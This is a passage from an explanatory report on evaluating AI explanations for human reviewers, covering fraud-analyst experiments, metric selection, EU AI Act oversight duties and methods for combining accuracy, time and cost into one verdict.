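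| Questions after each decision | About the explanation | About confidence and available information, in every condition |

The order of the three stages stayed fixed. The number of analysts also stayed at three, because no others were available for this work. Chen and Talwalkar (2023), in *Are model explanations useful in practice?*, recall that even these three had to take time away from their regular jobs to participate.

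The new measure, Percent Dollar Regret, is the revenue lost through wrong decisions as a share of what perfect decisions would have earned:

PDR = [sum of (β + δλ)v over refused honest payments + sum of αv over approved fraudulent payments] / sum of (1 + λ)v over all honest payments

Here v is the value of the payment, and the other letters are constants that the researchers estimated from the retailer's data and conversations with the analysts:

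- λ = 3 is the customer's future business, as a multiple of the payment. Customers returned about 2.3 times in a year, and the researchers wanted to count several years.
- β = 0.5 is the chance of losing the sale after a wrongful refusal. The data didn't show how often customers simply paid with another card, so the researchers treated the two outcomes as equally likely.
- δ = 0.1 is the chance of losing the customer's future business after a wrongful refusal.
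- α = 3 is the cost of approving a fraud, as a multiple of the payment. The paper gives it as −3 because it treats the cost as negative revenue.

With these values, approving an honest payment of $100 is worth $400 to the retailer. Refusing it loses an expected $50 from this sale and $30 from later ones, a total of $80. Approving a fraudulent payment of $100 costs $300.

The bank's analyst in the earlier two-by-two table refused 24 of 160 honest payments and approved 10 of 40 fraudulent ones. If every payment is for $100, the wrongful refusals cost $1,920 and the missed frauds $3,000. Perfect decisions would have earned $64,000, so the regret is 7.7%. Catching five more frauds would save $1,500, while correcting ten wrongful refusals would save only $800, even though it would raise accuracy by 5 points rather than 2.5. The size of each payment also matters, since a single missed fraud of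 $2,000 would cost $6,000, more than all the analyst's other mistakes combined.

Escalated payments count as correct, because a senior analyst can investigate further or call the customer, but each adds 600 seconds to the decision time.

### What the follow-up found

| What analysts saw | PDR | Mean time | Accuracy | Recall | Escalated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 9.5% | 79.2 s | 76.6% | 48.6% | 5.9% |
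| Data and score | 8.9% | 51.3 s | 82.2% | 49.3% | 2.2% |
| The same, with SHAP | 9.7% | 67.3 s | 81.9% | 38.4% | 3.2% |
| The same, with TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 65.6 s | 80.9% | 40.5% | 2.8% |
| The same, with LIME | 11.6% | 57.7 s | 83.2% | 38.7% | 2.6% |
| The same, with random features | 9.0% | 56.3 s | 82.7% | 38.7% | 1.2% |
| The same, with irrelevant features | 9.7% | 62.2 s | 81.2% | 29.9% | 1.6% |

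The score raised accuracy by almost 6 points and saved 28 seconds per payment, both significant changes. It hardly reduced the money lost, because the analysts refused fewer honest payments but missed as much fraud as before. None of the real explanation methods significantly changed the money lost, accuracy or escalations compared with the score alone. SHAP and TreeInterpreter significantly slowed the analysts, by about 16 and 14 seconds.

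The penalty for escalation strongly affects these times. It adds 35 seconds to the data-only average (5.9% of 600 seconds) and 13 seconds to the score-only average. About 22 of the 28 seconds that the score saved came from fewer escalations, and the analysts' own work took only about 6 seconds less. About 10 of the 16 seconds that SHAP added were extra reviewing time.

Analysts who saw LIME explanations were the most accurate and lost the most money, although neither difference from the score-only condition was significant. A retailer that chose by accuracy would pick the method that cost it most in this sample. To check whether their constants had determined the result, Amarasinghe and colleagues tried other values, such as a fraud penalty between one and six times the payment. No combination produced a significant difference in money lost between any two conditions.

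The explanations may still have been harmful. With 15% fraud, 500 payments contain only about 75 frauds, so the experiment could reliably detect only falls in recall of about 24 points or more. Recall was 9 to 11 points lower with the real explanations than with the score alone. That difference could easily be chance, but a true fall of this size would be expensive for a retailer that loses $300 on every $100 fraud it misses.

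The fake explanations served as placebos. The random explanations listed randomly chosen features, and the irrelevant ones listed facts such as the seconds in the payment's timestamp or the last two digits of the IP address. A score-only condition separates the effect of an explanation from the effect of the prediction. Amarasinghe and colleagues criticise an earlier study of anaesthetists for omitting this condition, since any benefit the study found could have come from the prediction alone. A placebo also separates the effect of an explanation's content from the effect of its presence, because seeing any explanation might lead people to slow down and think.

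Decisions with the placebos cost the retailer about as much as decisions with the real explanations. The irrelevant features also slowed the analysts about as much as the real explanations did. Analysts were slower with SHAP than with random features, but they saw SHAP first among the explanations and the placebos last, when they may have learned to ignore the whole panel. The fixed order again prevents a clear interpretation.

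The analysts' answers showed that they could tell the placebos from the real explanations. They rated the available information 4 or 5 out of 5 for 54% of decisions with the score alone, and for 60% to 68% with real explanations. With the placebos, the ratings fell well below the data-only level, although the payment data and the score were still on the screen. Analysts were sure of 24% of their decisions with the score alone, 27% with SHAP, 33% with TreeInterpreter and 36% with LIME. LIME had been the least popular method in XAI Test, but it now scored highest on both questions. The questions had changed, so the two sets of ratings don't directly contradict each other, but neither supports a general claim that fraud analysts dislike LIME.

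In interviews afterwards, the analysts described using the explanations in three ways. One analyst used them as pointers to parts of the data. Another stopped using them when they made no sense, and became much faster. The third checked each explanation carefully. Amarasinghe and colleagues think some of this checking may have happened only because the analysts were in an experiment, in which case explanations would take less time in daily work. The analysts also lacked the regular feedback on mistakes that they get in their jobs, which might teach them when an explanation is worth reading.

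### Why the two experiments reached different conclusions

The follow-up presents its conclusions as dramatically different from those of XAI Test, but part of that contrast is mistaken. The follow-up states that explanations produced a statistically significant gain in accuracy in XAI Test, while XAI Test reports that the gain was not significant. Neither experiment found that explanations significantly improved decisions compared with the score alone.

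The larger disagreement is about whether analysts do best with the payment data alone. XAI Test's recall and false positive rates can be used to calculate what its accuracy would have been with 15% fraud:

| What analysts saw | XAI Test, as published | XAI Test, at 15% fraud | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 77.0% | 76.6% |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 72.1% | 82.2% |
| The same, with TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 78.1% | 80.9% |
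| The same, with SHAP | 59.7% | 79.5% | 81.9% |
| The same, with LIME | 58.6% | 80.5% | 83.2% |

At the realistic rate, the data-only condition no longer ranks first in XAI Test, because the analysts were better at approving honest payments when they had explanations, and honest payments now make up most of the sample. The three methods finish in the same order in both experiments, though the gaps are small enough to be due to chance. The only real conflict left is in the score-only condition, which got 72% in one experiment and 82% in the other.

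This recalculation assumes that analysts would behave the same way whatever the share of fraud. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the balanced sample may have hurt performance, because analysts used to a low rate of fraud would expect most payments to be honest. Under their cost figures, for payments of equal value, refusing is the better choice when the chance of fraud is above 80 / (80 + 300), or 21%. Someone who knew only the overall fraud rate should therefore approve a payment in the real queue, where the rate is 15%, and refuse it in the balanced sample, where the rate is 50%. In XAI Test, the analysts kept approving about three quarters of the payments, which suits the real queue.

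The option to escalate may also have mattered, since it let analysts hand off difficult payments that they had to decide themselves in XAI Test. The analysts had also already worked with scores and explanations in the first experiment before they began the second. The researchers changed all these things together, so we can't tell from the results how much each contributed.

### Later tests with professional reviewers

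Both experiments used payments from autumn 2019, a single model and three explanation methods that list influential features. Their results don't show how the same analysts would perform with a written rationale from a current language model. Few later studies with professionals fill this gap, because most record their opinions without checking their decisions.

*Knowledge-Integrated Representation Learning for Crypto Anomaly Detection under Extreme Label Scarcity* (2026) had 24 anti-money-laundering professionals compare feature lists with explanations that trace a path through linked transactions. The professionals rated the path explanations higher on every quality and commented that the lists left them to work out a suspect's intentions themselves. In *LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making* (2026), three loan experts preferred explanations from a specially trained language model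 to those from the version without that training in 24 of 30 comparisons. Neither result shows whether the preferred explanations led to better decisions.

The crime-linkage study by Woodhams and colleagues also recorded behaviour, using eye tracking and a log of mouse clicks. The tool showed five features behind each predicted link, and the analysts looked at all of them, most often at geographical proximity and similarity in the offender's methods. They also kept checking the predictions against behavioural evidence from outside the model. When a fault made one chart display incorrect data, the analysts pointed it out. But the study had no condition without explanations and did not measure accuracy, so it can't show whether the explanations helped anyone find a true link.

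Two recent papers that measured performance report results consistent with the fraud experiments. In *You Know Why, but Still Rely*, Roch, Sievers and colleagues (2026) tested 139 people with knowledge of cybersecurity on decisions about blocking malicious web domains. Explanations did not improve their performance, and people who saw them reported lower trust in the AI. Participants applied their own criteria, and seeing the AI's may have made them more doubtful. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a reanalysis of earlier experiments, found that adding an explanation to AI advice did not make expert dermatologists more accurate. Combining their judgements with the AI's, each made independently, raised their accuracy by 3 percentage points.

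A field experiment with loan officers had more success by encouraging them to evaluate the AI's recommendations critically. With this encouragement, they made more accurate and fairer decisions, according to ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026). A bank that wants to know whether an explanation is worth the effort could include similar encouragement as another control condition, since it takes far less work to create.

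## How are metrics chosen for a particular use case?

Evaluators choose metrics based on the decision that reviewers make and which mistakes would be most serious. The same list of features might help a fraud analyst, a loan officer and a refused customer in different ways, so a metric that suits one can miss what matters to another.

### A procedure for choosing

At the bank, the choice could follow six steps:

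1. Name the reviewer and the decision. A fraud analyst releases or refuses a held payment.
2. State what the explanation is for. The list should help the analyst find the relevant evidence and notice when the fraud score is wrong.
3. List the costly failures. The analyst may miss a fraud, refuse an honest customer or fall behind with the queue.
4. Choose a measure for each failure, here recall, the false positive rate and decision time. Add ratings for anything that behaviour can't show, such as which entries analysts find unclear.
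5. Set a threshold for each measure, meaning the result that would lead the bank to adopt or reject the list.
6. Write all this down before collecting data, along with the sample size and the rules for excluding cases.

The choice of metric depends partly on who the explanation is for, because people want different things from it. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (Dhar, Brandl and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes developers, who improve the model; operators, who use its output to make decisions; validators, who audit it; and subjects, whom the decisions affect. The analyst is an operator and needs an explanation they can act on quickly. The customer is a subject and needs to understand the decision well enough to challenge it.

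The purpose should also be settled before anyone builds the explanation. Maxwell and Dumas (2023), in *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology*, warn that explanations can make people complacent or worsen their biases. In slides on their report, its publisher, the think tank CERRE (2023), recommends identifying the users and goals first, then discussing the trade-offs with those involved and documenting them. CERRE acknowledges that an explanation may work for most users and fail for some. An evaluator should therefore decide in advance which groups to report separately. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues recommend always reporting results separately for groups with different levels of experience.

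The healthcare review by Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues also includes a guide to choosing what to measure. Evaluators list the relevant properties, check which ones have an existing measure, and identify those that need no explicit feedback from participants. They rank the rest by importance, keep as many as participants have time for, and check the selection against the aims of the study. If nobody has established how well the AI performs, the guide prioritizes testing its capabilities over testing whether it supports decisions. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues have not yet tested the guide in practice.

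Thresholds should reflect costs. Suppose the bank reviews 10,000 held payments a month, 1,500 of them fraudulent, and the list saves 10 seconds on each. That is about 28 hours of work, worth $1,100 at $40 an hour. If a missed fraud costs $300, four more missed frauds a month, a fall in recall of less than 0.3 percentage points, would cancel the saving.

No realistic experiment could rule out such a small fall. By the sample-size formula from the fraud experiments, ruling out even a 5-point fall would take about 1,700 fraudulent payments per condition. The bank would do better to require a gain in recall, since detecting a rise from 50% to 60% would take only about 420 per condition. If the bank sets the threshold after seeing the results, the list's sponsor can choose one that the list has already passed.

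### What people want in different contexts

Liao, Zhang and colleagues, in *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts* (2022), asked people how important various qualities of an explanation are for different purposes. They collected 12 criteria from earlier research, including:

- faithfulness: the explanation is true to how the AI reached its output;
- completeness: it covers everything the AI used;
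- stability: it stays consistent across similar cases;
- uncertainty communication: it reflects how confident the AI is;
- translucence: it is open about its own limitations;
- comprehensibility: it is easy to understand;
- personalisation: it suits the user's needs and preferences.

The other five were compactness, interactivity, actionability, novelty and coherence with what the user already knows.

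The researchers also defined six usage contexts: improving a model, assessing what it can do, supporting decisions, adjusting how a system behaves, learning about a subject, and auditing a model. They assigned each of 35 experts on explainable AI to one of five applications, such as loan approval or medical diagnosis. The experts rated every criterion from 1 to 5 for each context. A second survey asked 32 online workers who owned financial assets the same questions, but left out the context of model improvement. These workers first had to pass a short training exercise on the criteria, and then imagined using an AI investment assistant.

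The combined ratings show some clear contrasts:

| Criterion | Supporting decisions | Assessing capability | Auditing a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 4.22 | 4.10 | 4.66 |
| Uncertainty communication | 4.31 | 4.24 | 4.06 |
| Translucence | 4.24 | 4.24 | 4.36 |
| Comprehensibility | 4.07 | 4.24 | 3.60 |
| Completeness | 3.34 | 3.45 | 4.28 |

Participants considered completeness much more important for an audit than for a decision, and comprehensibility less important for an audit than for a decision. One expert said that completeness matters for understanding the whole system, whereas someone using a single prediction needs to know how certain it is. Participants rated stability and completeness higher for learning about a subject, where people look for patterns that hold beyond one case. End users valued personalisation more than the experts did, at 3.88 against 3.14 overall.

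The experts' ratings did not differ significantly between the five applications. That is weak evidence that doctors and loan officers want the same things, because only about seven experts rated each application. The participants were also only imagining a task, and Liao and colleagues acknowledge that opinions may not match the effects on actual behaviour.

For the bank, the most useful finding may be the high rating for uncertainty communication, which evaluators would easily overlook. Liao and colleagues knew of no established measure for it, but they suggest testing whether people can tell from an explanation that a prediction is uncertain. The bank could mix payments the model is confident about with ones it is not, ask analysts which are which, and check their answers against the model's actual reliability on similar cases.

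Liao and colleagues also propose using the importance ratings as weights. Suppose one explanation scores 0.9 for comprehensibility and 0.5 for completeness, and another scores the reverse. The more comprehensible one leads by 0.72 to 0.68 with the weights for supporting decisions, and the more complete one leads by the same amount with the weights for auditing. These differences are so slight that small errors in the scores or the ratings could reverse either ranking.

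### Cheaper checks before human tests

Testing every candidate explanation on professionals is expensive. In *Evaluating Explainability*, Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues (2025) propose four checks for AI in medical imaging, to be done in order. The first three need no new study with clinicians. All four researchers work at the US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices.

The sequence starts with consistency, which is whether the explanation stays similar after small changes to the image, such as added noise or a slight rotation. It also covers plausibility, which is how well the explanation matches what a human expert would point to, and fidelity, another name for faithfulness. Only methods that pass all three are tested for usefulness, by checking whether clinicians do the task better or faster with the explanation than without it.

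Lago and colleagues tried the first three checks on two kinds of heatmap, which colour the parts of an image that influenced the model. Ablation CAM disables parts of the model to see how much each contributes to the prediction. Eigen CAM summarises the main patterns in the model's internal representation of the image. The researchers applied both to a model that detects breast lesions, using 150 synthetic mammograms. Half contained a lesion, whose exact position was known because the images were synthetic.

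One measure of plausibility was intersection over union, the area that two regions share divided by the total area they cover. If a heatmap's main region and the lesion each cover 100 pixels and share 50, the result is 50/150, or 0.33. Ablation CAM matched the lesions significantly better than Eigen CAM. To test fidelity, the researchers randomised parts of the model or removed the region that the heatmap highlighted, then looked at how the heatmap and the model's accuracy changed. Ablation CAM also did better on fidelity. In the consistency check, heatmaps could change noticeably with the radiation dose or the rotation of the image even when the model's accuracy stayed stable.

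With this order, a hospital could avoid asking radiologists to test a heatmap that shifts whenever a patient moves. But the framework has no pass marks, so each evaluator has to choose and justify them. Filtering by plausibility is also risky. Lago and colleagues describe a flawed model that uses patient information in the background of the image to distinguish sick patients from healthy ones. A heatmap that revealed this would have high fidelity and low plausibility. If the hospital rejected it as implausible, radiologists would lose evidence that the model was using the wrong part of the image.

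A safer rule would be to require plausible explanations only when the model is right for sound reasons, because a plausible explanation of a wrong output may make the mistake harder to notice.

### A system that selects explanation methods

Reis, Gonçalves and colleagues (2025), in *A context-aware decision support system for selecting explainable artificial intelligence methods*, built software that chooses between explanation methods using the opinions of people in the business. A data scientist first interviews them about their needs and discards unsuitable methods. Participants then rate their trust in the model before and after seeing each explanation. They also rate their satisfaction with the explanation, using items from the Explanation Satisfaction Scale.

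The software combines these ratings into a Degree of Trust-Satisfaction (DoTS) between 0 and 1:

DoTS = sum of E × [I × T + (1 − I) × S] / sum of E

The sums run over the participants. T is the average change in a participant's trust, rescaled so that no change gives 0.5, and S is the participant's average satisfaction, rescaled from 0 to 1. I is the importance of trust relative to satisfaction, and E is a weight for the participant's experience. If a participant's trust rises from 3 to 4 on every item, T is (1 + 4)/8, or 0.625. If they also rate every satisfaction item 4, S is (4 − 1)/4, or 0.75. When trust and satisfaction are equally important, this participant's score is 0.69.

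The experience weights can determine the result. In one of the paper's examples, two junior employees with weights of 0.25 give a method full marks, and a senior colleague with a weight of 1 gives it none. The method scores 0.33, whereas an unweighted average would be 0.67.

Reis and colleagues tested the system in the logistics department of Bosch's car-electronics business in Portugal, on a model that predicts demand for components. Five employees, mainly data scientists, and five academic researchers rated eight kinds of plot. The employees scored the waterfall plot highest, however trust and satisfaction were weighted. This plot is a SHAP display of how each feature moved one prediction up or down. Below it, the SHAP summary plot did better when satisfaction had more weight, and a plot of accumulated local effects, which shows how a feature influences predictions across many cases, did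 better when trust had more weight. The researchers preferred a different SHAP display, the decision plot.

The employees disagreed strongly about the waterfall plot, and Reis and colleagues attribute its lead partly to one person with more experience, who would account for a third of the group's score under their weights. They suggest a company that values agreement could choose the accumulated local effects plot instead.

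The test shows that the system can turn opinions into a ranking, but not that the ranking leads to better decisions. Reis and colleagues calculate DoTS from the participants' feedback, so it could hardly fail to reflect that feedback, but they count this as validation. The formula also rewards any rise in trust, so an explanation that lowered trust by exposing a faulty model would score badly. One of the trust items is "I am wary of the ML model", and the published formula doesn't reverse it, so greater wariness would raise the score unless the company corrected for this.

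The most accurate model in the study was a simpler, inherently explainable one, but Reis and colleagues chose another because they wanted to test explanations of an opaque model. A company without that research aim should consider whether the simpler model would meet its needs before comparing ways to explain the opaque one.

### How legal purposes change the choice

The law can require an organisation's explanations to serve people other than its reviewers. *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* identifies five purposes of explanation in EU law: letting people contest a decision, reducing the information gap between people and organisations, controlling a system's performance, evaluating its decisions, and making public administration transparent. It also distinguishes four groups of recipients: data scientists, the system's human operators, the people affected, and regulators,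 judges or auditors.

A lender that uses AI to assess loan applications must deal with at least two of these groups. The EU's AI Act treats assessing a person's creditworthiness as a high-risk use, except when the system is used to detect financial fraud. Article 14 requires that human overseers be able to interpret the system's output correctly and decide to disregard or override it, so displaying a list of features is not enough to show that an overseer can use it. Article 86 gives people affected by certain decisions a right to an explanation. *Explainability*, a compliance guide for engineers, links explanation methods to both articles but notes that the Act doesn't explicitly require such methods.

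For loan officers who oversee the system, the lender should measure over-reliance and under-reliance, and check that officers can override a recommendation in the time they normally have. It can also ask them whether they could tell when a recommendation was doubtful. If officers supervise a stream of automatic decisions instead of deciding each case, the lender should also measure how many errors pass before an officer intervenes.

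An applicant refused a loan can't override the system and may have days to study the refusal letter. To test its letters, the lender could give volunteers the facts about an imaginary applicant and a refusal letter. Half of the letters would rest on a mistake, such as an income recorded as €1,800 instead of €2,800. The volunteers would say whether they would contest the decision and why. The lender would count the mistakes they found and the sound decisions they contested. People who read slowly or know little about credit should take part, because results from confident readers alone could hide their difficulties.

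Satisfaction is a particularly poor measure for this purpose. A reassuring letter could leave applicants content and unaware that the lender had recorded their income incorrectly. Complaints would fall, and the lender might take this as a sign that the letter worked.

The Act's main duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The European Parliament adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the Act, in June 2026. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticises the change as more cosmetic than real. According to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, the duties for the standalone high-risk uses listed in Annex III, which include credit scoring, now apply from 2 December 2027. Other high-risk systems have until August 2028. The human oversight duties are unchanged. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last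 updated in October 2026, the Act is also expected to take full effect in 2028. A lender that wants evidence of effective oversight by December 2027 has about a year to collect it.

### Three scorecards

For the fraud queue, reviewers in the control condition see the score without the list. The bank could adopt the list if recall rises and the false positive rate doesn't.

| Metric | Kind | Reason |
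|---|---|---|
| Recall | Implicit | A missed fraud usually costs more than a wrongful refusal |
| False positive rate | Implicit | Analysts could raise recall just by refusing more payments |
| Mean time per case | Implicit | It determines how many analysts the bank needs |
| "The list pointed me to evidence I needed" | Explicit | It shows whether the list helps in the way the bank intended |

If payments vary widely in value, the money-based metric from the follow-up fraud experiment could replace the first two.

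In radiology, a doctor looks for lesions on a scan that the AI has already marked. Speed matters less here than in the fraud queue, so the hospital could record reading time and set only an upper limit on it.

| Metric | Kind | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity where the AI missed the lesion | Implicit | Marks can draw attention away from the rest of the scan |
| Sensitivity where the AI found the lesion | Implicit | Doctors may reject correct findings, the more harmful error in the brain-scan trial |
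| Specificity | Implicit | False alarms lead to needless follow-up tests |
| Confidence in each diagnosis, from 1 to 5 | Explicit | Marks that raise confidence in wrong diagnoses are dangerous |

In content moderation, a moderator decides whether a flagged post breaks a platform's rules. The explanation highlights words in the post and names a rule. A panel of policy specialists, who don't see the AI's output, supplies the ground truth. Appeals can't replace the panel because they mostly concern posts that moderators removed, so they provide little evidence about harmful posts that moderators left up.

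| Metric | Kind | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, separately for each language and dialect | Implicit | Highlighted slang may mislead moderators about some groups more than others |
| Share of removals that cite the right rule | Implicit | A user can't contest a removal properly if the notice cites the wrong rule |
| Agreement between moderators on the same posts | Implicit | A rule should not depend on who happens to review the post |
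| "I could tell why the post was flagged" | Explicit | Low ratings show the company which explanations to rewrite |

Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues' review includes nine studies that measured agreement between users because standardised care requires it. But moderators can also agree because they all follow the same wrong flag, so the company should never report agreement without accuracy.

### Tailored or standard metrics

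These scorecards would make results hard to compare. If a hospital reports sensitivity and a platform reports agreement between moderators, readers can't tell which explanation method did better. Reis and colleagues describe DoTS as comparable between businesses because the same inputs always give the same score, but this only ensures that the arithmetic is consistent. A 0.7 from five data scientists and a 0.7 from fifty warehouse managers could reflect different opinions, and the two companies may have used different weights.

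Tailoring metrics to a use case also gives evaluators more opportunities to make a product look better than it is. Suppose an explanation has no effect, and its supplier tests ten unrelated measures for an improvement at the 5% significance level. The chance that at least one appears to improve is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The supplier can then claim that this measure is the one that matters for the use case.

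Evaluators can limit both problems by adding the same core measures to every scorecard and registering the whole plan in advance. The core measures could be accuracy, over-reliance, under-reliance, decision time with a stated start and end, and one usefulness item with fixed wording. Every study would also include a condition in which reviewers see the AI's output without an explanation. To register the plan, evaluators file a dated copy with someone outside the project, so that readers can check whether the supplier later dropped any measures.

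Registration alone would not stop a supplier from planning a flattering study, because the supplier could openly commit to measuring only satisfaction. The shared core prevents this by requiring behavioural measures that the supplier might prefer to leave out. Standard reporting also helps. Lago and colleagues propose a scorecard that records each method's intended users, task, known failures and test results in the same format, but leaves the thresholds to each application.

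A shared core of metrics makes results easier to compare, though the tasks still differ. Because accuracy depends on the mix of cases and the AI's error rate, evaluators should publish the counts behind each percentage, split by whether the AI was right. Another team can then recalculate the results for its own mix of cases, as with the 15% fraud rate in the two fraud experiments. Reviewers may still behave differently when the mix changes, so a bank should use published results to choose which explanations to test and then test them with its own analysts.

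## How can accuracy, time and ratings be combined into one verdict?

Once the bank has measured accuracy, time and ratings, it still has to decide which explanation to adopt. In the earlier test of explanations A and B, reviewers were right 82% of the time with A and 84% with B. Suppose they took 40 seconds per case with A and 60 with B. Four ways of combining the measures can lead to different verdicts:

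| Method | What the bank must decide | Verdict on A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | A scale and a weight for each measure | Depends on both |
| Minimum thresholds | A pass mark for each measure | A if cases may take 50 seconds at most, B if accuracy must reach 83% |
| Removing options that another option beats | Only which measures to include | Keeps both |
| Expected cost | The cost of an error | B if an error costs more than about 16.7 minutes |

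### Weighted sums

A weighted sum puts each measure on a common scale, multiplies it by a weight and adds the results. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) combines scores for properties such as faithfulness into a "compliance score" between 0 and 1. It assigns the property scores by comparing methods with one another, so the scores have meaning only within that set.

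When scores depend on which options are compared, adding a poor option can change which one wins. Suppose the bank gives accuracy a weight of 60% and speed 40%, and on each measure scores the best option 100 and the worst 0. B gets 60 and A gets 40. Then a supplier offers explanation C, with 74% accuracy in 50 seconds. Nobody would choose C, because A is faster and more accurate. But C is now the least accurate option, which raises A's accuracy score from 0 to 80. A's total rises to 88, while B's stays at 60.

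A rank reversal occurs when a change that should not matter alters the order of the options. According to *On Intensity of Preference Rank Reversal in the AHP* (2025), the systematic study of rank reversal began with Belton and Gear, who showed that adding an inferior or nearly identical option can reorder the others. *PEJWAK* (2026) proves that fixing the ends of each scale in advance prevents this kind of reversal.

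The bank could fix its scales at 50% to 100% for accuracy and 0 to 120 seconds for time. C would then have no effect on the other scores, but the choice of scale would still matter. With the same 60% and 40% weights, each scale implies a different cost for an error:

| Ends of the scales | A's score | B's score | Implied cost of an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best and worst of A and B | 40 | 60 | 25 minutes |
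| Best and worst of A, B and C | 88 | 60 | 5 minutes |
| Fixed in advance | 65 | 61 | 6 minutes |

On the fixed scales, each percentage point of accuracy adds 1.2 points to the total, and each second saved per case adds a third of a point. Making one fewer error per 100 cases therefore adds as much as saving 3.6 seconds on every case, or 6 minutes over the 100 cases. A manager who agreed that accuracy deserves 60% of the weight probably didn't have any of these three trade-offs in mind.

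Changing the weights can also reverse the ranking. On the fixed scales, B overtakes A when accuracy has more than about 81% of the weight. The UK government's *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* gives a four-criterion example in which one option leads another by 85 to 78.5. Raising the largest weight from 50% to 60% and lowering two others puts the second option ahead by 83 to 82.5.

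The same guidance warns against basing weights on importance alone. Safety matters a lot in a family car, but it should have little weight in a choice between cars that are about equally safe. The guidance recommends swing weighting, in which people compare the gaps between the best and worst options on each criterion. The bank's managers would have to decide whether two more correct decisions per 100 cases matter more than 20 seconds saved on every case, rather than whether accuracy matters more than speed in general.

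### Formulas that combine speed and accuracy

Some researchers combine measures with a fixed formula, which avoids an argument about weights but still sets a trade-off between the measures. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), participants solved puzzles with different kinds of explanation, and each attempt scored 1/√(moves × seconds). Ten moves in 90 seconds therefore score the same as 30 moves in 30 seconds. That may be reasonable for a puzzle, but a similar formula for fraud review would fix the relative importance of errors and time regardless of what errors cost.

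Psychologists often use the inverse efficiency score, which is the average time for correct answers divided by the proportion correct. Lower scores are better. If correct answers take as long as the average answer, A scores 40/0.82, or 48.8 seconds, and B scores 60/0.84, or 71.4 seconds. Even with perfect accuracy, B would score 60 seconds and still be behind A.

*Telephone Games* (Liesefeld, Christie and Janczyk, 2026) traces the formula to a 1983 book that used it only as an illustration. In 2023 alone, 19 papers credited the formula to an earlier chapter that doesn't contain it. Simulations show that the score mostly follows response time.

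Liesefeld and colleagues prefer the balanced integration score, which standardizes accuracy and time by their spread in the data, then subtracts standardized time from standardized accuracy. In simulations, it was better at distinguishing a real improvement from a shift towards speed or caution. The score suits a psychologist studying ability, but its drawback for a bank is that it gives a standard deviation of accuracy the same weight as a standard deviation of time, whether an error costs $5 or $5,000.

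### Thresholds and dominated options

In a weighted sum, an explanation's speed can make up for dangerously low accuracy. The UK Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024) describes setting absolute minimums to screen out such options first. This works well when there is a reason for the limit, such as a legal deadline for a decision.

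A threshold doesn't account for how far an option is above or below it. With a limit of 59 seconds, the bank would reject B for being one second too slow, however much fraud it caught. Chance can also change the result near a threshold. If an explanation's true accuracy is 82%, a test on 100 independent cases will put it below an 80% minimum about a quarter of the time.

The bank can also remove every dominated option. One option dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. A dominates C, so the bank can drop C without choosing any weights. The remaining options, A and B, form the Pareto front, and the method gives no reason to prefer either.

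Adding measures makes it harder to eliminate options. If analysts rated C's wording slightly above A's, C would return to the list. Measured differences may also be due to chance, so the bank should be cautious about dropping an option that is only slightly worse than another.

### Expected cost and the break-even point

Expected cost puts time and errors in the same unit:

cost per case = review time + (1 − accuracy) × cost of an error

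If an error takes c seconds of reviewer time to put right, the average reviewer time per case is 40 + 0.18c seconds with A and 60 + 0.16c seconds with B. These are equal when 0.02c = 20, which gives c = 1,000 seconds, or about 16.7 minutes. B is better only if an error takes longer than that to put right. If an error takes 5 minutes, the average is 94 seconds with A and 108 with B. If it takes 30 minutes, the averages are 364 and 348 seconds.

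Errors rarely cost only reviewer time, but the bank can convert that time into dollars and compare it with its losses from errors. At $40 an hour, 16.7 minutes of reviewer time is worth about $11. A bank that loses hundreds of dollars on a typical error should choose B, provided that B's advantage in accuracy is real.

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) calls this figure the break-even defect cost and recommends reporting it without setting a price for errors, so that readers can compare it with their own costs. Health economists use the same calculation to compare the extra cost of a treatment with its extra benefit.

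Lijo applies it to an experiment in which management consultants did a task chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants without AI were right 84.5% of the time and took 37.7 minutes on average. Those with GPT-4 and an overview of prompting were right 60.0% of the time and took 26.2 minutes. They saved 11.5 minutes on average but made 24.5 more errors per 100 tasks, so the break-even point is 11.5/0.245, or about 47 minutes per extra error. GPT-4 was worth using on this task only if someone could catch and correct a wrong answer in less than 47 minutes.

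The break-even figure is very uncertain when the difference in accuracy is small. With 100 independent cases per explanation, the 95% interval for B's advantage runs from about −8 to +12 points. At +12 points, the break-even figure is less than 3 minutes. If B is actually less accurate than A, the extra time isn't justified, however serious the errors are. The bank should report the interval for the accuracy difference alongside the break-even figure.

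The importance of speed can change too. Twenty extra seconds matter little on a quiet afternoon, but more when payments are waiting and customers are giving up. Fraud analysts told Amarasinghe and colleagues in interviews that their goals depend on the client and the time of year, and that the required speed may differ around Black Friday.

### Different costs for missed cases and false alarms

Accuracy counts a missed fraud and a refused honest customer as equally bad. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, show this by writing the expected loss from errors as:

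loss = c × (1 − π) × false positive rate + (1 − c) × π × (1 − recall)

Here π is the share of cases that are fraudulent, and c is the cost of a false alarm divided by the sum of the costs of a false alarm and a missed fraud. When c is one half, the loss is half the error rate, so ranking by accuracy and by loss gives the same order. For other values of c, the two orders can differ.

Suppose 20 of the 100 payments are fraudulent and each payment is for $100. The follow-up fraud experiment put the cost of such a payment at $300 for a missed fraud and $80 for a wrongful refusal. B's 16 errors could be of different kinds:

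| | Missed frauds | Honest payments refused | Cost of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 14 | $2,320 |
| B, if reviewers miss more fraud | 7 | 9 | $2,820 |
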